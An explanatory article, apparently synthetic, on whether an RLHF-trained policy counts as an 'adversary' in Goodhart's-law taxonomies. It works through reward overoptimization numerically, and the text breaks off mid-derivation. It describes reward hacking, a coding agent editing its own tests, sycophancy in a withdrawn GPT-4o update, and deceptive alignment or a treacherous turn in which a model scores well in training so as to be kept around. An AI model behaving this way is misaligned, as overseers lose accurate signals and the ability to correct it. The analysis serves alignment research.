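# Whether a policy trained against a reward model counts as an adversary in taxonomies of Goodhart's law

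## How a policy is trained against a reward model, and who does the optimizing

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give responses that people prefer. A developer collects human judgements about responses, fits a second model (the reward model) to predict those judgements, and then trains the language model to score well on the reward model. The scores only approximate what people want, and enough training tends to produce responses that score high but serve people badly. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says roughly that a measure stops being a good one once somebody aims at it. Taxonomies of Goodhart's law sort these failures by cause, and the "adversarial" category covers failures caused by an agent with its own goals. Writers on AI safety disagree about whether a language model in training belongs in that category.

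### From human comparisons to a trained policy

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible response. Researchers call the model a policy when they treat it as a rule that maps each prompt to these probabilities, and training changes that rule.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT. The team began with GPT-3, a model trained to predict internet text, and hired about 40 contractors as labelers, who wrote good answers to prompts. The team then used supervised training on about 13,000 prompts with such answers to produce a starting policy.

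For each of about 33,000 prompts, a labeler then ranked four to nine responses to produce the preference data. A ranking of four responses yields six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine yields 36. Two labelers agreed only about 73% of the time, so the labels themselves were quite noisy.

The reward model is a network that takes in a prompt and a response and puts out one number. To connect such numbers to human choices, developers commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write as follows, with *r* for the reward:

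P(a person prefers *y*₁ to *y*₂) = exp(*r*(*y*₁)) / [exp(*r*(*y*₁)) + exp(*r*(*y*₂))]

When one response's reward is 1 higher than another's, the model predicts that people will pick it about 73% of the time. With a gap of 2, the prediction is about 88%. Only gaps matter, so the zero point is arbitrary. Training adjusts the network until the gaps fit the recorded choices as well as possible, but the fit is far from perfect. When Ouyang and colleagues split their labelers into groups, reward models were right about 72% of the time for labelers whose choices they were trained on and about 70% of the time for the others.

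The last stage needs no human labels. The policy responds to a prompt, the reward model scores the response, and a policy optimizer (here proximal policy optimization, or PPO) adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. This score is the proxy reward. The gold reward, which represents what the developer wanted, is not used at this stage.

If the policy optimizer did nothing except raise the average proxy reward, its ideal end point would be a policy that gives the single top-scoring response every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that this would happen even with a flawless reward model. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty, and the quantity to maximize becomes:

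mean proxy reward − λ × KL(policy ‖ starting policy)

The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. It is computed by sampling responses from the new policy, dividing each one's new probability by its starting probability, and averaging the logarithms of those ratios. It is zero if nothing has changed, and it grows as the policy comes to favour responses that the starting policy rarely gave. The coefficient λ (many papers write β) sets how heavily this movement is penalized. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to mitigate what they call overoptimization, the stage at which raising the proxy reward lowers the gold reward. The penalty might help because, as Rafailov and colleagues explain, the reward model is accurate only near the responses it learned from, and those came from the starting policy.

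The penalty's practical effect is less clear. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) argues that an explicit penalty often changes little compared with stopping training once the KL divergence reaches some threshold. In *Lecture 10* of his course on post-training, Nathan Lambert reports that the penalty is disappearing from recipes for tool-using agents, and that the 2026 models GLM-5 and Kimi K3 do without it. Many newer recipes also replace the reward model with an automatic check of the answer, which Lambert considers much less prone to overoptimization. Most of the argument about adversaries still concerns the classic arrangement, with a learned reward model and a penalty.

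### Goodhart's law and three ways a proxy fails

Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart said that a pattern in past statistics usually breaks down once somebody uses it "for control purposes". The more familiar wording, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, came later. Scott Garrabrant argued in his essay *Goodhart Taxonomy* that the law conflates at least four mechanisms.

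In regressional Goodhart, selecting for a high proxy value also selects for the error in the proxy, so the selected option is predictably worse than its score suggests. A basketball scout who goes by height alone will pick a seven-footer who is probably not as good over the best player, who is 6′3″.

In extremal Goodhart, strong selection on a proxy reaches cases so unlike ordinary ones that the proxy is no longer related to the goal in the usual way. Height usually helps in basketball, for example, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8′11″, needed leg braces to walk.

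In causal Goodhart, the proxy correlates with the goal but does not cause it, so intervening to raise the proxy does not advance the goal. For example, someone who wants to be taller might notice that good basketball players are tall and take up basketball, but playing won't make them taller.

The fourth mechanism is the adversarial one. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) later refined all four, splitting extremal Goodhart in two. One of the two kinds, "model insufficiency", occurs when somebody learns the relation between metric and goal from limited observations, and selection then moves away from the region where the learned relation is accurate. A reward model is such a learned relation, with the starting policy's responses as the observations. It also has regressional error, if only because labelers disagree. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the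 difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to that between interpolation and extrapolation, and adds that the extremal kind is harder to anticipate, since behaviour can change sharply as a system scales up.

Overoptimization is different from overfitting, though people often confuse the two. According to Lambert's *Lecture 9*, from the same course, an overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on fresh examples of the same task, whereas an overoptimized policy earns more proxy reward even on fresh prompts, but proxy reward was the wrong quantity to optimize. His example is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released on 25 April 2025 and withdrew three days later. OpenAI had added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which overpowered the main rewards during training. The new model's offline benchmark results looked good and test users preferred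 it, but it flattered people to an absurd degree.

### Four things called "the optimizer"

Most accounts of these failures say at some point that "the optimizer" exploits the proxy. The phrase can name at least four different things.

The word "optimizer" can refer to the developer. Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as the collapse of the relation between a proxy and "a goal which the optimizer intends". The optimizer in this definition has intentions and is harmed by the failure. Elsewhere they call this party the regulator. In RLHF, it is the company that trains the model.

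Machine-learning researchers more often use "optimizer" to mean the training algorithm. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines "optimising" as running a search process, such as stochastic gradient descent, that yields a sequence of candidate policies and tends towards those with higher proxy reward. Lambert also means the algorithm when he calls reinforcement learning "a very strong optimizer". From here on, "policy optimizer" refers to the training algorithm.

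*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) counts a trained policy as an optimizer only if the network itself searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective it represents internally. Behaviour alone cannot show whether a policy meets this test. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very well, but its designer did the optimizing. Similarly, a policy may earn very high proxy reward without optimizing anything. A policy that does run its own search is a "mesa-optimizer" in the paper's terms, and its objective may differ from the one the training algorithm used.

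Finally, "the optimizer" can be a search that produces one response without changing the policy's weights. In best-of-n sampling, a program draws *n* responses from a fixed model and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. Korbak and colleagues treat such methods and training as two ways to approximate a version of the starting model that takes account of the reward.

Much of the disagreement over adversaries comes from confusing the training algorithm with the policy it produces. Somebody might argue that the optimizer seeks out the reward model's mistakes, that whatever seeks out your mistakes is your adversary, and that the policy is therefore an adversary. The first premise is plausible if "the optimizer" means the training algorithm, but the conclusion is about the network that the algorithm produced. The same confusion can lead somebody to conclude from a policy's lack of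 aims that nothing in the system is pushing against the reward model, when the training algorithm is pushing very hard.

### A worked example with three responses

Suppose the starting policy gives only three responses to a prompt. A is vague and harmless, B is sound, and C is impressive but relies on a source that does not exist.

| | Starting probability | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
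| A (vague) | 0.899 | 0 | 0 |
| B (sound) | 0.100 | 2 | 2 |
| C (fabricated) | 0.001 | 3 | −1 |

The reward model scores A and B accurately but is badly wrong about C. This is plausible because a response that turns up once in a thousand draws has less than a 1% chance of being among the four to nine that a labeler ranks.

The policy that maximizes mean proxy reward minus λ times the KL divergence has an exact formula:

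new probability = starting probability × exp(proxy reward / λ) / *Z*

Here *Z* is the sum of the reweighted values, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a recent version of the proof. If π* is the policy in the formula, the objective can be rewritten as λ log *Z* − λ KL(policy ‖ π*). The first term is constant, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when the policy equals π*. A real training run only approximates this optimum.

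Take λ = 0.5, so that each proxy reward doubles before going into the exponential:

- A: 0.899 × exp(0) = 0.899
- B: 0.100 × exp(4) = 5.460
- C: 0.001 × exp(6) = 0.403

The total is 6.762, and dividing by it gives probabilities of 0.1329, 0.8074 and 0.0597. Mean gold reward is then 0.8074 × 2 − 0.0597 × 1, or about 1.56, and mean proxy reward is 0.8074 × 2 + 0.0597 × 3, or about 1.79. The same steps for other values of λ give the rest of the table.

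| λ | P(A) | P(B) | P(C) | KL divergence | Mean proxy reward | Mean gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.8990 | 0.1000 | 0.0010 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.5422 | 0.4457 | 0.0121 | 0.42 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.1329 | 0.8074 | 0.0597 | 1.68 | 1.79 | 1.56 |
| 0.2 | 0.0002 | 0.4025 | 0.5973 | 4.38 | 2.60 | 0.21 |

As the penalty weakens, mean proxy reward keeps rising. Mean gold reward also rises at first, peaks at about 1.60 near λ = 0.43, and then falls almost to where it started. At first the reweighting mostly moves probability from A to B, as the developer wanted. But C's proxy reward is one point higher than B's, so the odds of C against B, initially 1 to 100, grow by a factor of exp(1/λ). Once λ drops below about 0.22, that factor exceeds 100 and C becomes more common than B. As λ approaches zero, the policy gives C nearly every time and mean gold reward approaches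 −1.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, would call this a strong Goodhart effect, in which over-optimizing does harm, rather than a weak one, in which it is merely useless. They prove that which effect occurs depends on how heavy-tailed the discrepancy between measure and goal is. The example also meets Skalse and colleagues' definition of a hackable proxy, since going from λ = 0.5 to λ = 0.2 raises the proxy reward and lowers the gold. The numbers are not unusual in this respect. Skalse and colleagues show that, across all policies that choose at random among actions, a proxy that ranks policies differently from the true reward is always hackable unless one of the two rewards is constant.

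Best-of-n sampling gives the same rise and fall without training. If a program draws 30 responses from the starting policy and keeps the highest-scoring one, the mean gold reward is 1.83. With 1,000 draws, C appears at least once 63% of the time, is kept whenever it appears, and lowers the mean to 0.10.

The formula uses only the starting probabilities, the proxy rewards and λ. The gold rewards only fill the table's last column. If C's gold reward were 3 instead of −1, the reward model would be right about everything, and every probability in the table would stay the same. So the calculation doesn't represent the reward model's flaw or treat an undeserved high score differently from a deserved one. It also doesn't show what happens inside a real network that produces such probabilities, which could be a great deal. Still, the probability of a response that the developer would have wanted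 to avoid rose from one in a thousand to three in five because the reward model was wrong about it. This leaves open whether anything in the example is an adversary.

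## How the Goodhart taxonomies define an adversary

Whether the three-response example contains an adversary depends on what the word requires. The taxonomies require somebody other than the developer, with a different goal, whose actions make the proxy fail. They differ in how much this other party has to know. (An "adversarial example" in machine learning, an input that makes a model err, is a separate idea with a separate history.)

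### Garrabrant's original definition

In the adversarial case of *Goodhart Taxonomy*, somebody wants V but optimizes a proxy, U. An agent A has a different goal, W, which competes with V because both depend on the same resources. If A knows that U is the proxy, A has an incentive to make high values of U coincide with high values of W, and high U then stops coinciding with high V.

Garrabrant gives the example of aspiring NBA players who might lie about their height. The scout wants skilled players and selects them by reported height, while the player wants to be picked. A player who lies makes reported height a less reliable guide to actual height. A real seven-footer who plays badly also disappoints the scout, but has not misled anyone.

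*The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse*, an earlier version of the essay that Garrabrant now considers deprecated, gives a fuller example. An employer wants a working product and rewards programmers for lines of code. One programmer would rather be paid to slack off, so he writes a script that churns out lines that do nothing. He only has to break the link between lines of code and a working product at the highest line counts, where the employer is looking.

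The three-response example has very little of this. Response C is bad and scores well, but the formula contains no W, and nobody made C score well on purpose. The best-of-n version is an even clearer case, because the model that produces the 1,000 draws has no information about the reward model and its weights never change, yet mean gold reward still falls to 0.10. Garrabrant suggests that keeping a proxy secret may defeat an adversary who isn't superintelligent, for instance by not telling employees how their employer evaluates them. Secrecy wouldn't prevent the best-of-n failure, because that failure doesn't depend on anyone knowing the proxy.

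Unlike best-of-n, training carries some information about the reward model into the policy's weights with each update. That may or may not amount to knowing that U is the proxy. A policy can learn to favour confident answers because they scored well without representing that it is being scored.

Garrabrant counts some AI systems as adversaries. His main example is the treacherous turn, in which a superintelligent AI behaves well during training, while it is too weak to seize control, and stops once it can take over. Here V is good behaviour that lasts, U is good behaviour during training, and W is the AI's own plan for the universe. He gives the same analysis of the universal prior, a theoretical method of prediction that considers all computable hypotheses. A hypothesis could predict well for a while to gain influence, then use its later predictions to manipulate the world.

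In both cases the adversary has a goal other than a high score, and the score is a means to that goal. A policy whose only goal is reward is therefore an awkward fit. If W is the same as U, high U already coincides with high W, and the agent doesn't need to do anything to make them coincide. The outcome may still be very bad for the developer, because the policy's goal doesn't include V. But the failure then looks much like what would happen if the developer had maximized U alone.

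### The four subtypes and their formulas

Manheim and Garrabrant replaced the single definition with several. In their setup, a regulator has a true goal, *G*ᵣ, and acts on a metric, *M*ᵣ, by allowing only states of the world in which the metric reaches some threshold. Another agent has its own goal, *G*ₐ, and may have its own metric, *M*ₐ. The agent might act independently of the regulator, or the regulator might use incentives to get it to act on its behalf.

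In **adversarial misalignment**, an independent agent applies selection pressure of its own, knowing that the regulator will later apply different selection pressure based on the metric. The agent can cause damage through any of the other Goodhart mechanisms: by pushing the system to extremes, by adding to the regressional error that is always present, or by changing causes. Manheim's essay *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* says that this lets the agent "hijack" the regulator's optimization.

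**Campbell's law** is a more specific version, named after the observation that people corrupt a social indicator more as decisions come to rest on it. The agent chooses its metric after seeing the regulator's:

*M*ᵣ = *G*ᵣ + *X*

*M*ₐ = *G*ₐ × *X*

Here *X* is whatever raises the regulator's metric without serving the regulator's goal. The agent's metric, which multiplies a goal by unrelated noise, is useful only because of what the regulator does next. On its own, it would be a useless guide to the goal.

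Suppose that *G*ᵣ, *X* and *G*ₐ are independent and that each follows a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1. Over all states, the correlation between *G*ₐ and *M*ₐ is zero. (Manheim and Garrabrant allow *X* any mean, but the correlation is zero only if the mean of *X* is zero.) Now the regulator keeps only states in which *M*ᵣ is at least 2:

- *M*ᵣ is a sum of two standard normals, so its standard deviation is √2, and the threshold lies 2/√2 ≈ 1.414 standard deviations above the mean. About 7.9% of states pass.
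- The mean of *M*ᵣ among those states is √2 × 0.1468/0.0786, or about 2.64, where 0.1468 is the height of the normal curve at 1.414 and 0.0786 is the area beyond it.
- *G*ᵣ and *X* contribute equally to the sum, so each has a mean of about 1.32 among the selected states.

Since *X* is now usually positive, *M*ₐ mostly rises and falls with *G*ₐ. The regulator has raised the correlation between them from 0 to about 0.87, so the agent's previously useless metric is now a good one.

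The agent can exploit this by selecting first. For example, it could discard every state in which *M*ₐ is below 1 before the regulator applies its threshold to the remaining states.

| Selection applied | Mean *G*ᵣ | Mean *X* | Mean *G*ₐ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent only (*M*ₐ ≥ 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Regulator only (*M*ᵣ ≥ 2) | 1.32 | 1.32 | 0 |
| Agent, then regulator | 1.01 | 1.73 | 1.25 |

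The agent's selection achieves nothing on its own, because it is as likely to keep states where *G*ₐ and *X* are both very negative as states where both are very positive. The regulator then discards nearly all of the negative ones. As a result, the agent gets a mean of 1.25 on its own goal, and the regulator loses almost a quarter of what it would otherwise have gained. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) restates this model and calls the agent's metric "a purely parasitic choice", which seems right because the agent would have no reason to use it without the regulator.

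**Cobra effects** cover the agent whose goal the regulator has changed. The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, about British officials in colonial India who paid a reward for dead cobras and found that people had begun breeding them. Manheim and Garrabrant write the change as an addition:

agent's new goal = agent's original goal + *M*ᵣ

In a normal cobra effect, the agent then changes a cause of the metric that the regulator had overlooked or assumed was constant. For example, the regulator had assumed that dead cobras came from the wild population, but breeders added a source that had nothing to do with public safety.

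In a non-causal cobra effect, the agent's new goal has the same form, but the agent only selects among the states already available. For example, a hunter might go to remote places where cobras are plentiful and nobody lives. The hunter hasn't tampered with the count, because every snake counted was wild and is now dead, but officials can no longer learn much about safety from it. The agent's selection has produced a regressional or extremal failure.

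### Which subtype RLHF resembles

Manheim and Garrabrant do not discuss RLHF, so applying their subtypes to it requires interpreting their definitions. In the natural mapping, the developer is the regulator, the proxy reward is the metric, the gold reward is the regulator's goal, and the policy is the candidate for the agent.

Adversarial misalignment and Campbell's law both require an agent that knows the regulator's metric, or at least knows that selection on it is coming, and acts on that knowledge before the selection happens. Training roughly follows this order, since the policy produces responses and the policy optimizer then reinforces the ones that score well. Whether the policy is an adversary under either definition therefore depends on whether it picks its responses according to what it wants the optimizer to reinforce, not on how bad the result is for the developer.

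The definition of the normal cobra effect drops the explicit requirement of knowledge but requires the agent to change a cause. A coding agent that edits the tests used to score it would be a clear case. Ordinary chat responses are harder to classify. Suppose a reward model scores long answers higher, and the developer had assumed that length would stay roughly constant. The definitions don't settle whether a longer answer counts as an intervention on length, which would make this a normal cobra effect, or as a different choice from the set of possible responses, which would mean the policy is only selecting.

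The remaining type, the non-causal cobra effect, has the fewest requirements. The agent's goal must have been modified towards the metric, and the agent must apply selection pressure, but it doesn't need to know what the metric is for. According to Manheim and Garrabrant, incentives are only the usual way of modifying the goal, so the definition doesn't exclude direct changes to a network's weights.

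The resemblance is quite close in the mathematics. Taking logarithms of the formula for the ideal policy under a KL penalty gives:

log(new probability) = log(starting probability) + proxy reward/λ − log *Z*

The last term is the same for every response. So if one reads log-probabilities as preferences, the policy's new preference among responses is its old preference plus a multiple of the regulator's metric. In the three-response example with λ = 0.5, B goes from −2.30 to 1.70 and C from −6.91 to −0.91, so B stays ahead. With λ = 0.2, B reaches 7.70 and C reaches 8.09, so C moves ahead because the larger multiple of the metric outweighs the policy's strong original preference against it.

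But that reading holds only if log-probabilities can be treated as preferences. A loaded die also has log-probabilities, and it doesn't prefer sixes. The equation describes what the policy tends to output, and it would hold even if the policy had no goal.

The cobra story and RLHF also differ in who applies the selection pressure. In the cobra story, one villager has both the modified goal and the freedom to look for ways of satisfying it. In RLHF, training changes the policy, but the policy optimizer does the selecting. A policy that only samples responses doesn't search for high-scoring ones. This difference disappears if the network searches internally, as a mesa-optimizer does, and it may shrink when a model reasons at length about alternatives before answering. So RLHF resembles the non-causal cobra effect if a policy counts as having a goal, and fits it fully only if the policy also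 does some selecting of its own.

*Multiparty Dynamics* provides another way to classify a policy that knows nothing about its reward. Manheim says adversarial optimization involves an opponent whose model of the victim lets it "intentionally select" for cases where the victim's own model performs poorly. He uses a separate term, accidental steering, for failures in which several agents alter a system in ways that at least one of them did not anticipate. His general definition of a multi-agent failure doesn't require malice, so an unwitting policy would fall under accidental steering if it is an agent, and under ordinary single-agent failure if it isn't. It wouldn't be an adversary in his narrower sense in either case.

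### Adversaries that a search can produce

So far the agent has been someone the regulator already had to deal with. When a developer trains a model from scratch, it is less clear where an adversary would come from. *Embedded Agency*, in which Abram Demski and Garrabrant survey problems facing an agent that is part of the world it reasons about, answers that a search can find one. In a large and rich enough search space, they write, "there are bound to be some elements of that space which implement adversarial strategies".

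Demski and Garrabrant note that people often solve a hard problem by searching for something that solves it, as machine-learning researchers do when they train a translation system instead of writing one. A powerful enough search may find a mesa-optimizer, whose objective only has to be useful for the original one on the examples that the search checks. The mesa-optimizer might also become aware of the search that produced it, which would give it a reason to score well "purely in order to be kept around" while looking for signs that training had ended. Demski and Garrabrant call this the same story as adversarial Goodhart, since something agentic in the search space responds to the choice of proxy in a way that makes the proxy a bad one.

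In RLHF, the search space is the set of policies that the network's weights could encode, and the policy optimizer searches it. On this account, a trained policy can be an adversary even though the developer built it and never intended to give it a goal. But the claim is only that a rich search space contains some adversarial elements. It doesn't imply that training usually finds them, or that every policy that exploits a reward model is an adversary. The claim also concerns policies, so it doesn't cover a single response like C, which doesn't implement a strategy.

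In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant expect regressional failures to appear first as optimization becomes more powerful, then causal, then extremal, then adversarial ones. They offer this as a rule of thumb and report no measurements. If it holds, a fall in gold reward during moderate training is more likely to be extremal than adversarial, because extremal failures start earlier.

They also warn that the adversarial kind is harder to notice at low levels of optimization, because such adversaries may not exist until the search is powerful enough to find them, and one that does exist has reason to wait until testing is over. To show how badly testing can fail, they imagine looking for a program that only ever outputs 1, where a single 0 would be a catastrophe and nobody can read the code. Some programs of a given length print 1 for a very long time before printing 0. The longest such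 delay grows faster with program length than any computable function, so in the worst case, no number of 1s that a tester could feasibly observe would be reassuring.

Neural networks in practice may be nowhere near the worst case, but the example still shows a problem with the definition. Whether a policy is an adversary in this sense depends on why it scores well and what it would do later, and two policies with identical training records can differ on both.

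Garrabrant had already described something similar in the 2017 essay. In his example, somebody searches for a plan to reach Mars, and an adversary within the search proposes building a superintelligence that gets them there and also kills them. One possible defence is to choose a very simple proxy, such as getting to Mars as fast as possible, and optimize it so hard that any plan with something extra in it loses to one without. Garrabrant stresses that this defence is not good, just the best he has. It is also the opposite of his advice on extremal Goodhart, which is to pick an option with a high proxy value but not too high. Whether a failure is classed as adversarial or extremal can therefore change what one should do about it, at least in principle.

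### Whether the categories overlap

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* argues that the adversarial category is extremely broad compared with the others and is also a different kind of category. The regressional and extremal categories, and perhaps the causal one, have statistical definitions, while the adversarial category is defined in terms of agents. This difference makes it very hard to show that the categories exclude one another or that together they cover everything.

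The hunter who goes where the cobras are is an example of a failure that fits more than one category. It is extremal or regressional when classified by what happened to the relation between metric and goal, and adversarial when classified by who caused it. Manheim and Garrabrant seem to accept this overlap, since they define adversarial misalignment to include cases where the agent creates extremal effects or worsens regressional ones.

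One of Manheim's later models formalizes this point. A victim wants a high value of *x* but sees only a noisy reading of it, and the amount of noise depends on another variable, *y*. An opponent who wants *x* to be low can see both the readings and *y*, and steers the victim towards cases where the noise is large. The victim then picks a high reading that is probably a fluke. Statistically, this is regressional Goodhart, but because the opponent steered the victim towards the noisy cases, a victim who assumes they arose by chance will underestimate the noise.

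Because of this overlap, careful people can classify similar cases differently. *Some Comments* tries to subdivide the adversarial category by imagining a person with goal V who must delegate to an agent with goal W. One of its examples is a learning agent that was supposed to navigate a room. Walking out of bounds ended the episode without a penalty, and penalties inside were plentiful, so the agent learned to leave quickly. Krakovna and Kumar (2019), in *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law*, instead treat specification gaming, where a system satisfies the stated objective in an unintended way, as extremal. Their example is a boat-racing agent that circles, hitting the same reward blocks, and never follows the track. Both agents found a high-scoring behaviour that their designers had overlooked, and the classifications differ in whether the agent is treated as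 having a goal.

Krakovna and Kumar place most of what people call reward hacking outside the adversarial category. They class tampering, such as overwriting the reward function, as causal. They reserve "adversarial" for deceptive alignment, in which a trained system has its own objective and performs well in training in order to pursue it. Under their scheme, a policy that exploits a reward model's errors without such a plan would be a case of extremal Goodhart. They are less sure where adversarial effects belong in the scheme as a whole, because an adversary can exploit any gap between the true objective and the proxy, whatever caused it.

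Mateusz's *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* defines the adversarial kind of Goodhart failure without reference to an agent. It sorts failures by which part of a causal model was wrong, and treats the adversarial kind as a special case of the environment differing between when somebody learned the model and when they acted on it. This definition is simpler and would make the question of whether a policy is an adversary much less important, but it puts a basketball player who lies in the same class as a change in the weather. Mateusz also warns that precautions suited to random noise will probably fail against noise that somebody has selected to do harm, which is a reason to keep the distinction.

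Manheim replied to the objection in December 2019, in a comment beneath *Some Comments*. He agreed that the adversarial category was less clear than the others and said that he and Garrabrant had acknowledged this in their paper. His main argument was that all multi-agent failures are single-agent failure modes caused by misaligned goals or coordination failures. He added that they don't all involve delegating to an agent, since some are tragedies of the commons and in others one agent directly corrupts another.

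On this reading, the overlap between the two categories is not much of a problem. "Extremal" describes how the proxy diverged from the goal, "adversarial" means that another agent's aims caused the divergence, and a failure can be both. The boat race and the deceptive system might show the same statistical pattern. In RLHF, a fall in gold reward as a policy moves away from the responses that labelers saw is evidence of an extremal failure, but it can't by itself establish or rule out an adversary. On nearly all of these definitions, somebody would still have to show that the policy has a goal and that the goal contributed to the fall.

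## What machine learning means by an adversarial example

In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that changing an image too slightly for people to notice could make a neural network misclassify it. The researchers, who were the only adversaries in these experiments, started from ordinary photographs and used optimization to adjust the pixels until the network gave a high probability to a wrong class. They called the resulting images adversarial examples.

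### Definitions by origin and definitions by effect

In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) writes that he coined the term "adversarial example" while helping with Szegedy's paper, and that the field has no standard definition of it. He prefers to use it for inputs that "an attacker has intentionally designed to cause the model to make a mistake". The attacker doesn't have to start from a clean image or keep the change small. Goodfellow photographed an apple in a mesh bag, which a leading vision model tagged only as "material", and he counts the photograph because he deliberately looked for a setting that would fool the model. The attack doesn't have to succeed either. If only successes counted, every model would have a 100% error rate on adversarial examples, which would make the rate useless for comparing defences.

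This definition depends on where an input came from. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, adopt it and add that only who supplied the input makes it special. They treat an adversarial example as a move in a game between an attacker and a defender, so the phrase "requires a clear concept of an adversary". Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK*, also define adversarial examples by origin, but they count an input only if somebody crafted it to fool the model and it did. *MagNet* (2017), which proposes a defence, explicitly excludes natural inputs that a classifier gets wrong. Researchers already call those test errors, and finding them by brute force would take a lot of human labelling.

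For *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019), Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues downloaded real photographs, discarded every image that either of two standard classifiers got right or nearly right, and picked clear images by hand from the rest. They began with 81,413 dragonfly photographs and kept 80. A network not used in the filtering classified about 2% of the final 7,500 images correctly, while people classified roughly 90% correctly.

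These photographs are adversarial because of their effect on the model. *Boosting Imperceptibility of Stable Diffusion-based Adversarial Examples Generation with Momentum* (2024) defines natural adversarial examples as all realistic, naturally occurring images whose predicted label differs from the true one. Under this broad definition, if a classifier gets 78% of ordinary test photographs right, the other 22% are all adversarial examples. *Err on the Side of Texture* (2024) states that whatever misleads the model in such an image "was not explicitly crafted by an adversary".

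The two kinds of definition overlap in practice. Hendrycks and colleagues searched for failures, much as Goodfellow did with his apple, so their photographs arguably qualify by origin too. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) also gives evidence that the errors attackers find and the errors models make on randomly corrupted images are manifestations of the same phenomenon. If this is right, the existence of an error is weak evidence about whether anyone was looking for it.

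The official taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) falls somewhere in between. Its 2025 edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues), defines an adversarial example as a modified test input that "induces misclassification or misbehavior" in a deployed model. The definition doesn't mention an attacker, and it requires the input to cause such a failure. But somebody has to modify the input, and the taxonomy excludes flaws that cause failures without any adversarial use, such as plain inaccuracy.

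In the three-response example, the fabricated response C is an adversarial example by effect, because the reward model gives it 3 when its gold reward is −1. It isn't one by origin unless somebody designed it to fool the reward model. The NIST wording fits awkwardly because C isn't a modified version of any other response, although a reward model with fixed weights is arguably in deployment while a policy trains against it.

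### A threat model for the policy optimizer

Security researchers avoid some of this vagueness by writing down a threat model, which usually specifies the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) recommends one even for research unrelated to security. If a system fails one time in a billion, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, but a determined search might find it. The attacker can therefore be purely hypothetical, used only to measure the worst case, so writing a threat model for a policy optimizer doesn't assume that anything in RLHF is malicious.

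The policy optimizer maximizes the average score minus a KL penalty. Causing errors is not part of its objective, but that alone doesn't rule it out as an attacker. Goodfellow points out that an attacker's interests need not be the exact opposite of the defender's. For example, an intruder who tries to fool a face-recognition lock wants the lock to make a mistake only as a means of getting into the building. But the intruder can't get in without fooling the lock, whereas a policy optimizer can also raise the score by producing good responses.

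The policy has little information about the reward model, because PPO gets one number for each response and doesn't use the reward model's weights. Vassilev and colleagues call this capability query access, and they would class an attack that relied on it as a score-based black-box attack. Outside attackers can often make only a few queries. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) mentions an image-checking service that would charge about $2,400 for a million queries. A developer owns the reward model and can query it as often as computing power allows.

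The policy can produce any text, so the optimizer's capability is almost unlimited. Gilmer and colleagues call this an unconstrained input. The KL penalty restrains the policy and resembles the cap on pixel changes in image research, but it serves a different purpose. According to Goodfellow, researchers cap the change to an image so that its true class stays the same and they know the correct label without asking a person. The KL penalty does not ensure that the gold reward stays the same. In the three-response example with λ = 0.2, the trained policy gives C about 597 times as often as the starting policy did, so each C incurs a penalty of 0.2 × log(597), or about 1.28. The penalty would be no lower if C were an excellent response with the same proxy reward.

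The difficulty of defence also depends on who commits first. Goodfellow says defenders usually win if the attacker commits first, because they can train on the attacks, but that defence is extremely difficult if the defender commits first. A developer who freezes the reward model before training the policy is a defender who commits first. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) reproduces an Atari experiment in which researchers froze a trained reward model and trained a new agent against it. The reward model's scores rose while the real game score plummeted. Leike and colleagues suggest collecting human feedback throughout training so that people can correct loopholes in the reward model as they appear.

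Leike and colleagues also note that an agent has less direct control over the model's input than the usual attacker. Someone attacking an image classifier can set every pixel, while an Atari agent can only press buttons, so to show the reward model a misleading screen it has to find a way of playing that produces one.

This limitation matters much less for text, because a chat policy's response goes to the reward model with no environment in between. Somebody else still chooses the prompt, and the optimizer receives a response's score only after the policy has produced the response. Leike and colleagues' remark also applies more to agents that use tools than to chat policies, because part of the text that the grader receives comes from sources such as a web page or a compiler.

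### The estimator that training and attacks share

Policy-gradient algorithms and some black-box attacks must both raise a score without knowing the internal workings of the model that assigns it. They use the same formula to estimate which direction of change will raise the score.

Write π(*y*) for the probability that the policy gives response *y*, and *r*(*y*) for the proxy reward. The average score is:

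average score = Σ π(*y*) *r*(*y*)

The optimizer needs the gradient of this sum, meaning the direction in which to change the policy's weights so that the average rises fastest. The reward model's scores don't depend on those weights, so only π changes:

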